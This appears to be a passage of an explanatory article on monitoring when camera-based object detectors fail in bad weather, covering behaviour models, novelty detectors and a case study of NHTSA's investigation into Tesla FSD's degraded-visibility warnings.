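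A behaviour model that uses the same camera as the detector can fail at the same moment, but it doesn't always, because its task is different. The detector needs enough detail to find a worker, while the behaviour model only has to detect that the detail is missing. For example, it can easily recognise that an image whited out by low sun is too poor for the detector to use.

The dangerous images look normal but have lost something important. A film of grease on the lens may blur a distant cyclist but leave the nearby road sharp. Pale dust over a pale road may hide a worker without looking like a dust cloud.

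Suppose that a share *c* of the detector's failures has a cause that always deceives the behaviour model too, and that the model misses a share *m* of the other failures. It then misses

*c* + (1 − *c*)*m*

of all failures. In the earlier invented example, the detector failed in 200 of 10,000 frames and the behaviour model missed 10% of those failures, or 20. If greasy lenses and similar faults cause 15% of the failures, the model misses all 30 of those and 17 of the other 170. The total is 47, more than twice as many. A test with simulated rain measures *m* but doesn't reveal *c*, because the simulated images contain no grease.

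One remedy is a separate weather sensor, such as a rain sensor or an instrument that measures visibility. It doesn't need the camera, so a dirty lens doesn't affect its readings. But it measures only the air where it is mounted, so it may report clear air while a truck throws up dust 30 metres ahead. It also can't detect grease on the lens. Radar or a laser scanner can also help, by finding an object that the camera-based detector missed. This reveals a failure even when neither the weather sensor nor the behaviour model has indicated a problem.

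### Weather that nobody simulated

An oracle trained on rain, fog and flare will still assign a category to a snowstorm, though it has no basis for one.

Running a novelty detector alongside the oracle can catch some of these cases. The gate would accept the oracle's prediction only for images similar to those the oracle was trained on, and otherwise use the fallback. The novelty detector therefore has to be trained on the oracle's training images, including the simulated rain. If it were trained only on the component's clear-weather images, it would flag every rain shower, and the rover would never use the oracle in the conditions it was built for.

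This arrangement also addresses the reality gap. If real rain looks unlike the simulated rain, the novelty detector should flag it, warning that the oracle has no evidence for its prediction. But a large gap makes the oracle pointless, since the vehicle would stop or slow down in all real rain anyway.

Novelty detectors also miss some conditions. The one that Dario and colleagues tested, for example, largely missed frosted blur. A vehicle with both monitors would therefore still miss some unforeseen conditions, though probably fewer than with the oracle alone.

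### A new detector with an old behaviour model

When developers retrain the detector, the behaviour model still predicts the old detector's failures. The rover will then slow down unnecessarily if the new detector works better in rain, or rely on it when it shouldn't if it works worse. A detector can get worse in bad weather even when its average score rises, because gains on the many clear images can outweigh losses on the few foggy ones.

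Developers could rebuild the behaviour model each time they update the detector. With Enlil, this may take less work than building the first model, because three of the oracle's four parts estimate the weather in the image, which doesn't depend on the detector. In principle, developers can keep those parts, run the new detector under the contexts already in the archive, and retrain only the last part, which converts weather into a category. For 1,200 contexts and 500 photographs, that requires 600,000 runs of the detector but no new search.

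A new search is needed if the categories are no longer balanced. For example, only 150 of the 400 contexts that compromised the old detector may compromise the new one. The archive would then contain too few examples of serious failure, and the new detector's weak points may lie in weather that the first search discarded.

Developers can check whether the old oracle is out of date by re-testing 60 randomly chosen contexts. If the update has changed the category of 5% of all contexts, the re-test has a 95% chance of finding at least one change. Reusing the same photographs ensures that any difference comes from the detector. The check takes 30,000 runs, so developers could do it after every update.

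The camera's software can cause the same problem. If an update changes how the camera handles glare, both models receive different images, even though nobody has retrained either.

### Tesla's degraded-camera detector

The best-documented case on public roads comes from an investigation by the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. This driver assistance software steers and brakes while the driver watches the road, and it relies only on cameras. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021. It then introduced a "degradation detection system", software meant to recognise when the cameras can't see well enough and warn the driver.

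NHTSA's documents don't describe this software as predicting how far FSD's performance will fall. It may only recognise poor visibility, so it is similar to a behaviour model but may not be one. But both have the same purpose, and if either fails, the vehicle is left relying on cameras that no longer work properly.

NHTSA opened the investigation on 17 October 2024 after four reported crashes, and by March 2026 it had identified nine, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, the software didn't detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or didn't warn the driver until immediately before the impact. The conditions of concern include glare and airborne dust. NHTSA also found other crashes in similar surroundings in Tesla's responses, and in each of these FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

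FSD failed to detect the vehicle ahead, and the software that should have warned of poor visibility either failed to detect the problem or reacted too late. Sharing a camera can make both fail together, but the published findings don't establish that this was the cause. The thresholds may have been too high, or the training data may have contained too little glare.

Tesla began work on an update to the detection software on 28 June 2024, a day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. Tesla concluded that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. When NHTSA published its findings, it did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it.

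Nine crashes can't show how often the software fails, because the file includes only drives that ended in a crash. It omits foggy drives where the warning came in time, and those where the warning never came but the road was empty. NHTSA also believes crashes could have been under-reported, because Tesla described limits in its data and labelling that prevented a uniform search for crashes with FSD engaged.

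### What the regulator wants to know

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA moved the case from a preliminary evaluation to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage of investigation. The engineering analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles (NHTSA, 2026), up from an estimated 2.4 million in the preliminary evaluation.

In July, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 groups of questions in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Several of them would suit any behaviour model. NHTSA asks about two versions of the detection software, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". For each, Tesla has to give the size of the training, validation and test sets, the number of examples with fog, glare and airborne dust, and the threshold for a warning. It must also count the correct warnings, false warnings, missed failures and cases where the software was right not to warn.

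NHTSA needs all four counts because any one of them can be misleading on its own. It also asks about every change since April 2023 meant to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and whether each change left more real problems undetected. A higher threshold reduces needless warnings but may delay real ones.

In April 2025, Tesla announced "direct photon counting", a new way of processing camera signals that it said removes the effect of glare. NHTSA also asks whether Tesla adjusted the warning thresholds as a result. If it didn't, the monitor could be outdated. If the new processing makes glare look milder without restoring all the detail, an old threshold could suppress a warning that the driver still needs. If it restores the detail, the old threshold could cause false alarms.

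NHTSA also wants Tesla to list the conditions that the software can't recognise, but even an honest answer would leave out any that Tesla hasn't discovered.

The letter mentions an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. The document's contents aren't public, and its title alone is poor evidence that radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes.

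The answers were originally due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September for eight of the questions, including those on the crashes, photon counting and false alarms. The questions on training data and on conditions the software can't recognise kept the August deadline. The public may never see the answers, since Tesla can ask NHTSA to keep them confidential. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) shows that Tesla did this for its entire response to an earlier follow-up question. The investigation was still under way in October 2026, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026).

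### Updates and averages

Tesla began to release version 15 of FSD in November 2026 with a new vision encoder, the part of the network that turns camera images into features the rest of the network uses. According to the release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), Tesla trained the encoder on millions of internet videos and also improved how the car adjusts its speed in bad weather. Developers need to re-test a failure monitor after a change of encoder.

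Tesla says the new encoder improved the rate of critical interventions 25-fold. *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) points out that Tesla hasn't defined a critical intervention or said what it compared the rate with. Tesla also reports about 6 million miles per major collision with FSD engaged, but nobody has independently audited that figure.

Even an accurate overall collision rate, like overall recall, would be a poor measure of the danger in fog. Suppose one mile in a thousand is in dense fog and the collision rate there is 100 times the rate elsewhere. The overall rate is then only about 10% higher than it would be if fog were as safe as clear weather. A car that averages 6 million miles per collision would average about 6.6 million without the extra danger.

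### A driver as the fallback

FSD relies on the driver to take over, so a correct warning helps only if it comes early enough. NHTSA asks Tesla how long the system takes to detect an obscuring condition after it first appears, and how much time then passes before the warning and before disengagement. The car keeps moving during each of these delays, which leaves the driver less distance in which to react.

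A car travelling at 100 km/h covers 27.8 metres a second. If the software needs 1 second to recognise glare and another half second to issue a warning, and the driver needs 2 seconds to respond, the car travels 97 metres before it begins to brake. Braking at 6 metres per second squared takes another 64 metres, for a total of about 160 metres. In fog with 100 metres of visibility, a warning issued only when the vehicle ahead should be visible is too late. The software has to warn of the fog itself, or slow the car down before anyone knows whether anything is in the way.

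The driver also has to notice the warning. NHTSA asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. It also asks whether public statements lead drivers to overestimate the system, including one by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, that FSD "can operate in all conditions". A driver who believes that may not take a yellow alert seriously.

Version 15 monitors drivers less strictly in the faster driving profiles, according to the release notes in Teslarati, though it also improves monitoring of drivers who wear hats or sunglasses. Less strict monitoring may annoy fewer drivers, but if it lets them look away for longer, it makes them a less reliable fallback.

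In October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car. Digital Trends reports that the driver told investigators he had been asleep with FSD engaged. If his account is right, an accurate warning on the screen would have been of little use. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active or that poor visibility played any part.

### Rules for leaving the intended conditions

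NHTSA is treating the missing warnings as a possible safety defect, but its letter doesn't set a detection rate that the software has to reach. The letter uses several terms from SAE J3016, an industry standard for describing driving automation. That standard defines who is responsible for the fallback, but not how reliably a system must recognise fog.

UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which can drive on certain roads without constant supervision. It requires a strategy for detecting weather that shortens sensor range and for responding to it, for instance by slowing down or returning control to the driver. If the driver doesn't take over when asked, the vehicle must perform a minimum-risk manoeuvre, such as stopping. A behaviour model could be part of this strategy, but the regulation doesn't require one.

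A robotaxi without a driver has to manage its own fallback by slowing down, pulling over or stopping. Tesla put a small number of its Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the cars have no conventional steering wheel or pedals, so telling the passenger to take over would be pointless. NHTSA is auditing how Tesla certified the vehicle under federal safety standards, not how it performs in fog.

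A fleet operator can also keep its cars off the road. Waymo, for example, paused its robotaxi service in the San Francisco Bay Area during a flash-flood warning in December 2025. Such a pause needs only a weather warning, so it works even if every camera-based monitor would fail. But it also stops cars on dry streets, and it can't address hazards too local for a weather warning, such as the dust behind a single truck.
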